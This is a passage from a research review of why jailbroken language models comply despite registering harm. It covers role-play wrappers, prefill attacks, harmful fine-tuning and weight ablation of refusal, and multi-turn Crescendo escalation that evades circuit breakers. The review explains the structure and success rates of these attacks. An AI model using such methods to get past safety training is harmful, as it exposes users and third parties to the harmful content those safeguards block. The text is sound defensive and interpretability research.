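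The claim that a jailbroken model "still knows" the request is harmful is well supported for suffixes, reasonably supported for personas and wrappers in Llama models, and wrong for many rewrites and for code attacks at the moment when the model would have to refuse. Even where the claim holds, "knows" overstates the evidence. Zhao's inversion task showed that models use the harmfulness signal when someone asks them about harm, but the task used only plain requests. It would be easy to test whether a model under a persona or suffix attack would still answer questions about harm correctly.

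These are also small open models, mostly of 7 to 14 billion parameters, tested on one message at a time. In a conversation, harmful intent can build up over several turns without any single message containing all of it. Studies that have tracked the harmfulness signal through such conversations have produced conflicting results.

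## Role-play framings and the loss of the signal before the reply

Chua and colleagues found that a persona attack left the harmfulness signal high and the refusal signal low. But they compared the attack with plain requests, so the role-play text alone could have changed the readings, and they tested the whole prompt as one block. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) avoids both problems by putting a harmful request and a matched harmless one inside the same role-play text, then varying the text part by part while keeping the request the same.

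### One request, with and without the role-play

The researchers wrote four role-play wrappers, each casting the model as a professional working on an exercise, a briefing or a study. Each wrapper contains a persona, a scenario that includes the request, and closing instructions about the task and the answer's format. The request itself is undisguised. The harmful requests came from two standard collections, 520 from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B.

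Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and collection. With role-play, they refused between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four wrappers. Gemma's refusal rates without role-play are uncertain. It refused 52.7% of the AdvBench requests in this run but 98.8% in a separate run that covered 257 of them and used a different labelling method. The drop under role-play is too large for labelling to explain, but the labelling method affects which requests count as refused.

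For the internal readings, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged activations over two spans of tokens: the request itself, and the template tokens at the reply-start position. The request reading is therefore not at the request-end position of earlier studies, because in a wrapper the closing instructions follow the request. At each span and layer, they took the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. Let $r$ be this contrast without role-play and $\delta$ the same contrast inside a wrapper. Their score is the share of $r$ that remains in $\delta$:

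$$\rho(\delta \mid r) = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\|r\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means the wrapped contrast is as strong as the plain one along the same direction, 0 means none of it remains along that direction, and a negative score means it has reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score "harmfulness retention" at the request and "refusal transfer" at the reply start. Both scores measure the gap between harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper, so any shift the wrapper causes in both kinds of request cancels out.

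They then sorted the harmful requests that each model refused without role-play by whether it still refused them inside the wrapper. The table gives the scores on AdvBench, averaged over wrappers and the last quarter of the layers.

| Model | Request, refusal lost | Reply start, refusal lost | Request, refusal kept | Reply start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
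| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | no cases | no cases |

At the request, the contrast between harmful and harmless keeps roughly three quarters of its strength or more, whether or not the model goes on to refuse. At the start of the reply, it keeps about a tenth when refusal is lost and between a quarter and a third when refusal survives. The pattern on HarmBench was the same but at a higher level, with 0.09 to 0.25 at the start of the reply when refusal was lost and 0.35 to 0.40 when it survived. Chowdhury and colleagues call this weakening between the request and the reply safety-relay attenuation.

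About 70% of the contrast at the start of the reply was lost even when the models still refused the request. When the attack succeeded, the loss was greater by only 0.15 to 0.21 on the same scale.

There is also no fixed score below which refusal fails. In Llama on AdvBench, successful attacks with the historical-study wrapper had a mean score of 0.26 at the start of the reply, while the few requests that Llama still refused under the academic and military wrappers averaged 0.20 and 0.15. Within each wrapper that produced both outcomes, though, refused requests scored higher than successful attacks.

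Some of those groups are tiny, with only four kept refusals for Llama under the academic wrapper on AdvBench and none for Qwen2.5. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a single reference contrast, computed from separate requests, and dropped wrappers with too few kept refusals, trying minimums of 5, 10 and 20. The gap at the reply start remained in all 18 combinations of model, collection and threshold, ranging from 0.22 to 0.45. These checks reuse many of the same requests, so they are evidence that the gap is stable, but not an independent replication.

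### Why "relay" names a pattern and not a mechanism

Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements do not establish what the term suggests, a signal that weakens as it travels from the request to the reply. One reason is that tokens receive no information from later ones, so the closing instructions cannot change the activations of a request that precedes them. The architecture therefore guarantees part of the contrast's survival at the request. The persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request and could have changed its activations, so their small effect there is a real finding.

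The score also combines changes in the contrast's length and direction. A score of 0.2 can mean that the contrast kept its direction and shrank to a fifth of its length, or that it kept its length and turned almost to a right angle. Chowdhury and colleagues measured the two changes separately for the lost refusals. At the request, the contrast kept 88 to 100% of its length, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90 to the plain contrast. At the reply start it both shrank and turned, keeping 17 to 42% of its length, with a similarity of 0.29 to 0.66. Shrinkage distinguishes lost refusals from kept ones more reliably than turning does. It was greater for the lost refusals in all 20 settings where the researchers could compare the groups, while the turn was greater in 13.

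A smaller difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests shows that the two kinds of request have become more alike at the position before the reply. It does not show how much information about harm a later layer could still recover. The scores alone also cannot show whether the harm signal was not relayed to that position or the model had already decided, for other reasons, to answer both. The last quarter of the layers is a poor place to tell these explanations apart, since directions there may reflect little more than the first word of the reply.

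### Restoring refusal at the start of the reply

Interventions are better evidence because they change the activations at the start of the reply without changing the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues' "repair" adds the missing part of the contrast ($r - \delta$) to the activations of a wrapped harmful request. With the best layer and strength, repair raised refusal to 100% under at least one wrapper in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. The reverse intervention removed the plain contrast's direction from unwrapped harmful requests and suppressed up to 96.8% of refusals. Both worked best in the middle layers: 10 to 12 of Llama's 32, 13 to 18 of Qwen2.5's 28, and 17 to 28 of Gemma's 42. These are well before the last layers, so the edits do more than set the first word of an apology.

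The figures are optimistic because the researchers built the directions from the same requests they used to measure the effect, and reported the strongest setting. The figures also vary by model and wrapper. Under the academic wrapper, repair reached only 71% in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, it raised refusal by 99 points under the red-team wrapper but by 0.2 points under the military one. Removing the contrast's direction from plain AdvBench requests lowered Qwen3's refusal by at most 6.4 points. Refusal in Qwen3 seems to depend much less on this one direction.

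A stricter test used requests that a model refused without the wrapper but answered inside the complete wrapper. The researchers estimated a direction for the wrapper from about half of these requests by comparing the complete wrapper with a control that had the same persona, task and rules but put the request last, outside the scenario. Subtracting this direction at the reply start raised refusal on the remaining requests from 0.6% to 78.6%, while random directions of the same size changed it by at most 1.2 percentage points. Applying the edit to the last tokens of the request instead raised refusal by only 1.8 points. This is limited evidence that the location matters, because the direction was estimated at the reply start and had no particular reason to work elsewhere.

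They also split the edit into a part along the ordinary refusal contrast, measured on plain requests, and a part at right angles to it. In a version of the test with fixed settings for each model, the whole edit raised refusal by 42.5 points, and the part along the ordinary contrast raised it by 38.3. Role-play therefore seems to act mostly on the same structure that produces everyday refusals, which is consistent with what Arditi and colleagues found for the suffix they studied.

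Other work suggests that this does not hold for every model or every way of inducing a persona. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that in Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention layers, role-play attacks still succeeded 38.0% of the time after an edit that amplified refusal, and 17.5% of the time when the edit also suppressed a persona direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) used steering to induce a compliant persona. In Llama, adding the refusal direction in early layers did not restore refusal, but removing the persona direction in a late layer did.

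None of this amounts to a defence, because the edits also make models refuse harmless requests. In prompts without a persona, Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the activations towards their average without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 54.5 points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

### Which parts of the text and which parts of the model

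The persona, scenario and closing instructions in a wrapper each have little effect alone but raise harmful compliance much more when combined. Averaged over Llama, Gemma, Qwen2.5 and both collections, harmful compliance was 13.9% for plain requests, 17.7% to 26.4% with one part added, 50.5% to 65.8% with two, and 80.2% with all three. A judge model labelled the replies and marked about 16% as uncertain across the four models. If every uncertain label were wrong in the least favourable way, the scenario and the closing instructions would still each raise compliance when the other was present, but the persona might add nothing.

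To find which components carry the effect, Chowdhury and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench requests in the red-team wrapper, without the persona. They ran the same request with and without one part of the text and copied a chosen component's output from one run to the other, only at the reply-start tokens. They chose the components on a small set of requests, then measured the effect of the same components on 258 others. The table gives changes in percentage points.

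| Component copied | Text part varied | Harmful compliance, copying from the run without the part | Refusal, same copy | Harmful compliance, copying in the other direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attention heads, layer 15 | Scenario | −56.2 | +62.8 | +20.5 |
| All attention, layer 15 | Scenario | −37.2 | +43.4 | +10.9 |
| MLP, layer 13 | Scenario | −23.3 | +27.9 | +7.0 |
| Three attention heads, layer 12 | Closing instructions | −29.5 | +35.3 | +1.2 |
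| MLP, layer 10 | Closing instructions | −33.3 | +39.1 | +10.9 |

Three of Llama's roughly one thousand attention heads could undo most of the scenario's effect. They had a larger effect than their layer's entire attention step, so other heads in that layer must counteract them. Of three randomly drawn groups of heads, one included a selected head and cut compliance by 37.2 points, while the other two left it unchanged or raised it. Copying in the opposite direction had a much weaker effect, so these components help sustain compliance but do not start it by themselves.

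The same kind of copy, applied to all of layer 15's attention, cut harmful compliance by only 8.5 points with the persona present, compared with 37.2 points without it. The effect is probably spread over more components in the complete role-play, which works best as an attack.

The researchers also tested the hypothesis that the layer 15 heads respond to instructions to carry something out rather than analyse it. Copying the heads' outputs between the two kinds of instruction changed compliance by 44 to 59 points, as predicted. But copying them between two wordings of the analysis instruction also changed compliance, by −12.5 points for one pair and +25.0 for another. The heads are therefore sensitive to wording in ways the hypothesis does not cover.

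Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether the layer 10 MLP acts through the layer 12 heads. If it did, restoring those heads to their original outputs should have weakened the MLP's effect. Restoring them made no difference, while restoring random heads weakened the effect slightly. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the selected components influence refusal by unidentified routes, and they leave open whether the components act through the contrast that the reply-start score measures.

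### Larger models, written reasoning and automated role-play

Llama 3.1 70B resisted the red-team wrapper better than the 8B model. Its harmful compliance on AdvBench rose from 2.5% to 34.2%, while the 8B model's reached 91.5%. When the attack succeeded on the 70B model, the contrast at the request scored 0.74 and the contrast at the start of the reply scored 0.07, compared with 0.17 for requests the model still refused. These scores are averages over all layers, so they are not directly comparable with those of the smaller models, but the ordering is the same. The researchers did not test whether the heads they found in the 8B model have counterparts in the 70B model.

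Automatically generated role-play prompts gave a similar result. Chowdhury and colleagues modelled them on an earlier attack called GUARD and tried three for each of 50 requests. At least one worked for 46 to 62% of requests, depending on the model. The successful prompts scored 0.88 to 0.94 at the request and 0.05 to 0.09 at the reply start. This extends the pattern beyond the researchers' own four wrappers, but the test had no comparison group of failed attacks.

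Letting the model reason before it answers did not help much. With thinking on, Qwen3 complied with 91.1% of wrapped AdvBench requests and 87.9% of wrapped HarmBench requests. The contrast at the reply start kept more of its length than with thinking off, but its cosine similarity to the plain contrast was only 0.14 on AdvBench and 0.08 on HarmBench. A reading at that point may miss the decision, because the template tokens come before the reasoning text and a reasoning model can still change course while it writes.

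Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, found that models playing a role can note a safety risk in their reasoning text and still comply. Malicious personas increased unsafe compliance, while benign ones improved safety. A stated risk is a different kind of evidence from a contrast in activations, but both suggest that role-play can prevent refusal without removing the model's recognition of harm.

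### What a later turn in the same role-play would inherit

Chowdhury and colleagues tested single messages, so applying their results to conversations is inference. Suppose a user sets up a role-play in the first turn, the model complies, and the user then makes a second harmful request. If refusal is lost at the template tokens before a reply, the role-play text must cause that loss again before each reply, and can do so as long as it stays in the context. Deleting that text should restore refusal at once, unless the model's own compliant answer, which also remains in the context, has a similar effect.

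Role-play text also seems considerably less effective when it precedes a request than when it encloses it. In the control that put the persona, task and rules first and the request last, adding the complete-wrapper direction lowered refusal by 42.9 points on average, so the models must have been refusing at least that share of the requests before the edit. The same models had answered these requests when the scenario enclosed them. The framing may therefore weaken when a plain request comes in a later turn, which resembles that control, though a real conversation would also include a reply in character before the request.

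The harmfulness signal at the request might be easier to disrupt in a later turn than in the first. In a single message, the closing instructions come after the request, too late to affect the signal there. By the second turn, those instructions and the rest of the first exchange come before the new request, so they can affect how the model processes it. The high scores at the request in these experiments therefore do not rule out a loss of the signal there later in a conversation.

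## Compliance forced through the reply's opening or through the weights

Role-play jailbreaks add text around the request, but two other interventions make a model comply without changing the user's message. A prefill attack supplies the first few words of the model's reply, so the model has to continue from an opening that already agrees to help. Someone with access to the weights can instead modify them so that the model complies without any special input.

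### Why the harm reading before the reply cannot change

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied the prefill attack mainly in four small chat models from three families. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from the Alpaca collection of ordinary instructions. For each model, Kwon trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the activation at the last token of the prompt. Qwen2.5 1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests without the attack and three with it. Kwon checked 48 of the replies that contained no refusal, partly with an automatic rule and partly by hand, and 45 gave coherent harmful content.

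On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe's average score was 0.975 for harmful requests that the model answered, 0.966 for those it refused and 0.055 for harmless requests. This looks like a discovery about the model, that it registers harm at full strength while complying, but the architecture guarantees that the attack cannot lower the score. Suppose the prompt has $n$ tokens and the attack adds $k$ more at the start of the reply. No token receives information from later ones, so at every layer $l$

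$$x_n^{(l)}(t_1,\dots,t_n,\,t_{n+1},\dots,t_{n+k}) = x_n^{(l)}(t_1,\dots,t_n)$$

As Kwon points out, the probe's input is therefore identical with and without the attack. The match between answered and refused requests is also unsurprising, because the two groups contain almost the same prompts. Under the attack, each of the four models refused at most five requests per hundred, so Kwon took the refused group from runs without the attack.

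The experiment measures how well each model separates harmful from harmless requests before the attack, and how much the attack changes the model's behaviour. The last two rows of the table show larger models, which Kwon added to check whether the pattern depends on size.

| Model | Refusal without the attack | Refusal with the attack | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.996 |
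| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 5% | 1.000 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.990 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 24% | 1.00 |
| Phi-3-medium 14B | 100% | 15% | 1.00 |

Kwon calls the last token of the prompt the decision point, which suggests it is the template token just before the reply, where other researchers read refusal. Most of the models refused nearly all the harmful requests, so the probe may have learned a mixture of harmfulness and refusal. This hardly matters for a prefill attack, because the added tokens come after both positions where these signals are usually read. For the same reason, the refusal signal at the reply-start position must also be the same with and without the attack. Suffixes and role-play lower that signal before the reply begins, but a prefilled model complies even though the signal is intact. A strong refusal signal at the start of the reply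 is therefore not enough to make the model refuse once someone else has written the first words.

The harm signal may still contribute to refusal. Kwon tried a weaker opening, and the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The probe score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.63 at a layer fixed in advance and 0.72 at the best layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words separated them no better than chance. The sample is small, and the requests also differed in topic and severity.

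The architectural guarantee holds only for the turn of the attack, because in the next turn the supplied opening comes before the new request, as a role-play's closing instructions would. Kwon tested only single requests.

### Restoring refusal inside the reply

If the signals before the reply are intact, the failure must occur in the reply. Kwon tested this, mostly in Qwen2.5 1.5B, by editing activations in the reply while the attack was in place. The table compares each edit with a control. Without any edit, the model refused at most 7% of harmful requests.

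| Edit to the reply's activations | Refusal | Control | Refusal with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation where the reply starts with the average for harmful requests | 97–100% | Use the average for harmless requests | 97–100% |
| Add the harm direction, layer 12 | 48% | Random direction of equal size | 14% |
| Add the harm direction, layer 8 | 33% | Random direction of equal size | 16% |
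| Add the harm direction, computed from separate requests, layer 12 | 42% | Random direction of equal size | 13% |
| Add the difference between refusing and complying replies | 74% | Random direction of equal size | 0% |

The most dramatic result is in the first row, but in its control, replacing the activation with the average for harmless requests restored refusal just as well. The effect therefore has nothing to do with harm. The edit probably works by breaking the continuation, after which the model defaults to refusing.

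The harm direction did better than its control, but random directions produced between a third and a half of its effect in the two main tests. Across 24 random directions, refusal ranged from 0 to 60% at each layer, so a few of them outperformed the harm direction. Kwon picked layer 12 because it gave the best result in an earlier search, which inflates the 48%, but the advantage over random directions held when the direction came from separate requests. The harm signal can therefore contribute to refusal inside the reply, but far from reliably.

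The last row is the most effective edit that passed its control. Kwon averaged the activations early in ordinary refusals, subtracted the average for replies under attack, and added the difference to new attacked replies. The edit raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. A similar test in Phi-3-mini restored refusal to 69%, against 2% for the control. But the difference comes from replies in which the model was already refusing, so it includes whatever accompanies writing a refusal. The result shows that a refusing state is enough to bring refusal back, but it gives little evidence about whether the harm signal would produce that state by itself.

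To test where the edit matters, Kwon split a window of 22 tokens into halves. The window held the supplied opening and the 18 tokens after it. Adding the harm direction to the first half restored refusal to 42%, about the same as adding it to the whole window. Adding it to the second half restored 6% even at double strength. When the edit covered only tokens the model had generated, refusal never rose above 3%. So the edit has to change the activations of the words the attacker supplied.

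Kwon also removed the first generated tokens' attention to those supplied words. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. When an equal amount of attention to other prompt tokens was removed instead, refusals were at 1%. Kwon then repeated the test on the base version of the model, which has no refusals to restore because it has had no safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, and the control again made no difference. The result was similar in the 7B base model.

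A supplied opening therefore seems to work mainly because any language model tends to continue consistently from the text already there. Safety training adds a small effect. When the cut took probability away from the compliant continuation, about a quarter of it went to refusal words in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model. In the 7B chat model, however, the cut removed the harmful content but did not restore refusals. The same tendency could matter in a conversation, where the model may also continue consistently from an earlier compliant answer, but a fresh request separates that answer from the new reply.

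Kwon also reports a measurement that failed its control. At the first position of the reply, the projection onto the harm direction was 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it. But supplying a cheerful, irrelevant opening after the same harmful requests lowered the projection further, to −0.82. The projection depended on the words at that position, so it could not measure the model's response to the request. Other readings taken during a reply may have the same problem, but readings at the end of a request or at the template tokens avoid it because those tokens are the same in every condition.

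### Whether probes read harm or alarming words

All these readings assume that a harm probe responds to harm and not just to alarming words. In *False Sense of Security* (2026), Cheng Wang and colleagues found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Classifiers based on simple word counts performed as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of prompt.

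Kwon tested the probe, which was trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probe gave these harmless questions an average score of 0.21 and flagged 12% of them. The unsafe prompts averaged only 0.49, and the AUROC for separating the two groups was 0.79. The probe therefore did more than detect alarming words, but it recognised harm much less well in prompts phrased differently from its training data. Adding a second source of harmful examples to the training data raised the average score of unsafe prompts to 0.89, but it also raised the share of harmless questions flagged to 64%.

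A second check used a fixed list of alarming words to sort requests into four groups of 120.

| Requests | Average probe score | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 0.983 | 100% |
| Harmful, without them | 0.982 | 100% |
| Harmless, alarming | 0.225 | 59% |
| Harmless, ordinary | 0.035 | 8% |

Harmful requests scored the same with or without listed words. However, both harmful groups came from AdvBench, the probe's training source, so the probe may be recognising AdvBench's style. The lower scores on XSTest's unsafe prompts suggest that style plays a part. In the third row, the model refused more than half of the alarming but harmless questions, although the probe scored them low. Zhao and colleagues found a similar mismatch for harmless requests that a model refuses.

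*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared probes on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, against classifiers that saw only the text. The training data was XSTest, in which both safe and unsafe prompts contain alarming words. On types of XSTest prompt held out from training, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, and the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. On prompts from a different source, OR-Bench, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text-only classifier fell to 0.640. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's advantage almost disappeared.

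At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, no more than 3% of ordinary instructions, and 29 to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. So the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. A threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. The labels are the benchmark's own moderation decisions, some of which may be wrong, and the study involved no jailbreaks.

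This objection is strongest when a harm score stays high under a jailbreak, because the surviving words could explain the score. Such a result needs harmless requests with similar wording as a control. The request's vocabulary cannot explain a fall in the score for the same request after a jailbreak or several turns of conversation, because the words have not changed. Comparing a request's score in a fresh conversation with its score in a later turn is therefore a sound design even with an imperfect probe, as long as the comparison does not depend on a threshold.

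### Models that comply because their weights have changed

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared three ways of changing the weights of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B so that they answer harmful requests. The methods were reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its replies; supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example replies; and ablation of the refusal direction from the weights. A judge model scored the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and all the altered models scored close to 5.

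The researchers then had each model judge the harmful requests instead of answering them. They asked whether the request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether it sought usable harmful guidance. They read the answers from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, so a model couldn't fail by writing in the wrong format. In a separate test, they added a reminder to the prompt that the model should consider whether the request was unsafe before replying. The table combines the two tests.

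| Model | Change to the weights | Judgement that requests are harmful | Harmfulness of answers | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Reinforcement learning | Close to the original model's | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen | Supervised fine-tuning | Collapsed | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen | Ablation | Partly weakened | Near 5 | Moderate fall |
| Llama | Reinforcement learning | Close to the original model's | 5.00 | 2.70 |
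| Llama | Supervised fine-tuning | Collapsed | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Llama | Ablation | Close to the original model's | Near 5 | Larger fall |

The models changed by reinforcement learning are the clearest case of models correctly judging requests harmful and answering them anyway. They rated the requests as policy violations that an assistant should refuse, but gave harmful answers to them. In Qwen, the reminder removed the harmful behaviour completely, so the model could still use its judgement when prompted to.

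Kabir and Tiganj call the reminder's effect on the fine-tuned models negligible and attribute this to a lost representation of harm. That fits Qwen but not Llama. The fine-tuned Llama's score fell by 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points for the Llama changed by reinforcement learning. Damage to the fine-tuned Llama may explain its low score. Its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 2.4% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 68.3% to 0% on coding problems. A model this damaged may give harmless answers because it can no longer write useful ones. The same damage could have contributed to the collapse of its judgements about harm, although the judgements of the fine-tuned Qwen, which lost much less ability in mathematics and coding, collapsed too.

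The models' descriptions of themselves did not predict their behaviour. In the examples that Kabir and Tiganj give, the Qwen models changed by reinforcement learning and by ablation denied being more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests. The Llama models changed in the same ways said they were more likely to comply, but so did the original Llama.

### What fine-tuning leaves in the activations

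Activation measurements suggest that fine-tuning damages the harm signal less than the collapsed judgements imply. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models until they accepted harmful requests and found that the harmfulness score at the end of held-out requests was almost unchanged. They report a similar result for the refusal representation. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Llama chat models and a Qwen programming model. Between 97% and 98% of harmful requests then succeeded, but probes on the late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97.

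Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each version of each model, so their result shows that the information is still present, perhaps in a different form. A stricter test would be to apply the original model's probe to the altered model without retraining it. Tsatsos did this for ordinary successors of base models, such as chat versions and reasoning models. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A harm signal can evidently survive considerable changes to the weights, though none of those successors had undergone harmful training.

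In the Tsatsos result, harm probes worked even on base models, which had never received safety training. Separating harmful from harmless requests evidently does not depend on safety training, so a high probe AUROC after harmful fine-tuning does not show that any of the safety training remains.

Kabir and Tiganj tested more directly what remained of the refusal mechanism. They took the refusal direction $v$ from the original model and moved the altered model's activation along it towards the original model's value:

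$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \lambda\,(\alpha_{\text{original}} - \alpha_{\text{altered}})\,v$$

Here each $\alpha$ is the projection onto $v$ for the same prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the repair, where $\lambda = 1$ restores the original value exactly. The repair strongly restored refusal after ablation, which had removed nearly all of the refusal signal. It worked only partly in the models changed by reinforcement learning, which had kept much more of the signal than the fine-tuned ones, and it had almost no effect in the fine-tuned models. Adding more of the signal can't be expected to help much when most of it is present and the model still complies. The reinforcement-learning case therefore resembles the prefilled reply, where an intact signal also fails to produce a refusal.

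The loss of refusal signal in the fine-tuned models conflicts with what Zhao and colleagues found, possibly because the fine-tuning was so severe. To match the other methods' harmfulness, Kabir and Tiganj had to train further than they wished, and they caution that the greater damage may partly reflect the training settings. They tested two models and did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

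Fine-tuning can also make a model start to refuse and then comply. For 32 requests, a Qwen model fine-tuned by Tian and colleagues had at least a 90% probability of opening its reply with a refusal. In 22 of these cases, it began by refusing and then gave harmful content. Measuring refusal only at the start of the reply would have counted these 22 replies as safe.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) ablated one direction from the weights of a single layer. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in an OLMo model and from 100% to zero in a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. Probes for moral content remained perfectly accurate in all three. Moral content isn't the same as harmfulness, but the result agrees with Kabir and Tiganj's finding that an ablated Llama's judgements stayed intact.

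If a model's weights have been altered, its answer to an unrelated harmful request is not evidence of carry-over, because the change applies in every turn. A safety reminder changes only the text, and Kabir and Tiganj placed it in the same prompt as the harmful request, so it remains open whether a reminder would still restore refusal several turns later.

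## Gradual escalation and two conflicting readings of the harmfulness signal

In a gradually escalating jailbreak, a user begins with harmless questions related to a harmful topic and moves towards the goal in small steps, often by asking the model to expand on its last answer. Crescendo is the best-known attack of this kind. Unlike a single-message jailbreak, which has to contain the whole harmful request in some form, these attacks don't need any one message to state the full request, so it is unclear where in the conversation the harmfulness signal should appear.

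Two studies of multi-turn jailbreaks reached nearly opposite conclusions. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that a model's activations on its own harmful reply look more benign when more of the conversation is in its context. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that harmful and harmless conversations become easier to tell apart in later turns, and concluded that the attacks do not work by suppressing the harmfulness signal.

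### The same reply with more of the conversation in view

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and a version hardened with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it starts producing harmful content. They manually ran five successful Crescendo conversations against the hardened model, because the verdicts of automated judges did not always match their definition of success.

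They then kept the final reply fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. From a conversation of $n$ turns, they gave the model only the last $k$, so $k=1$ includes just the last message and its reply, and $k=n$ includes the whole conversation. They recorded activations only at the tokens of the final reply. These tokens are the same for every $k$, so the reply's wording cannot explain a change in the reading.

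For reference, the researchers took 2,400 harmful and 2,400 ordinary exchanges from the circuit breakers' training data, each with one prompt and one reply. They trained a small neural network to tell the two kinds of reply token apart, and it correctly classified 99.7% of held-out tokens in the original model and 99.9% in the hardened one. These figures probably overstate its accuracy on new replies, because the researchers split the data by token, so tokens from one reply could land in both the training and test sets.

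In both models, the classifier tended to label fewer of the final reply's tokens harmful as $k$ grew. With the full conversation included, the reply was closer to the ordinary examples than to the harmful ones. Four of the five conversations showed a sharp drop between $k=1$ and $k=2$. This drop is hard to interpret because the last message of an escalating conversation is often a short follow-up that makes little sense alone, so at $k=1$ the model processes a detailed answer to a fragment. Part of the drop may come from the text becoming coherent.

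When the researchers replaced the conversation before the reply with a blunt statement of the harmful goal, the share of reply tokens labelled harmful rose considerably. The same answer therefore looks harmful after a harmful request and ordinary after a series of innocent-looking questions. Putting the whole history into one user message gave nearly the same readings as the real conversation, and the attack still worked in four of the five cases. The model seems to treat its own earlier answers much like the same text pasted in by a user. Blocking the final reply's attention to those earlier answers raised the harmful share in some conversations and made little difference in others, where the user's messages were probably the main influence.

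Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message lacks explicit harmful content, so the activations stay in a benign region and the model complies. By the last turn, the context contains everything the model needs for a harmful answer. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) describes a multi-turn attack that instead moves the activations from the refusal region to the compliance region in a single step.

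The evidence covers only five conversations, one attack and two versions of one model. In the original Llama, the readings come from the last layer, where an activation mostly determines the next word. Bullwinkel and colleagues also caution that they can't tell how much their classifier captures harmfulness rather than some other difference between single exchanges and Crescendo conversations. The experiment also does not show whether a harmfulness signal was present at the end of the user's message, before the model began to answer, because they took readings from the reply.

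### Why circuit breakers miss escalating conversations

Circuit-breaker training compares two copies of a model, one frozen and one in training, on the same harmful exchanges. It penalises the new activations for resembling the old ones:

$$L = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{original}},\, h_{\text{hardened}})\big)$$

The penalty reaches zero once the two activations are at right angles, and by then the model can no longer continue the harmful text coherently. A second term keeps activations on ordinary exchanges close to their original values. The model learns to disrupt activations like those of the harmful examples, which were single exchanges. The defence therefore does not trigger if an escalating conversation produces activations like those of ordinary exchanges.

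The success rates fit this account. In its developers' tests, the circuit breaker defence cut the success of unseen single-prompt attacks to 3.8% on average. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful goals, 54.2% succeeded against the model with circuit breakers and 64.2% against the original. Success against the model with circuit breakers ranged from 7.1% to 94.4% across goals. They planned 20 attempts per goal, but 20 attempts cannot produce a rate of 7.1%, so some must be missing from the results. The 3.8% and 54.2% also come from different requests and judges, and the Crescendo attacker had up to ten turns and ten retries. Only part of the gap may therefore be due to the conversation itself.

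If single-exchange training is the problem, training on conversations should help. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B in *X-Boundary*. They also tested a modified method, X-Boundary, which adds a term that separates harmful examples from safe ones about sensitive subjects. The table shows attack success rates for Crescendo and ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack, and the share of harmless prompts that the model refused on PHTest, a set of prompts that tend to provoke unnecessary refusals.

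| Training | Crescendo | ActorAttack | Harmless prompts refused |
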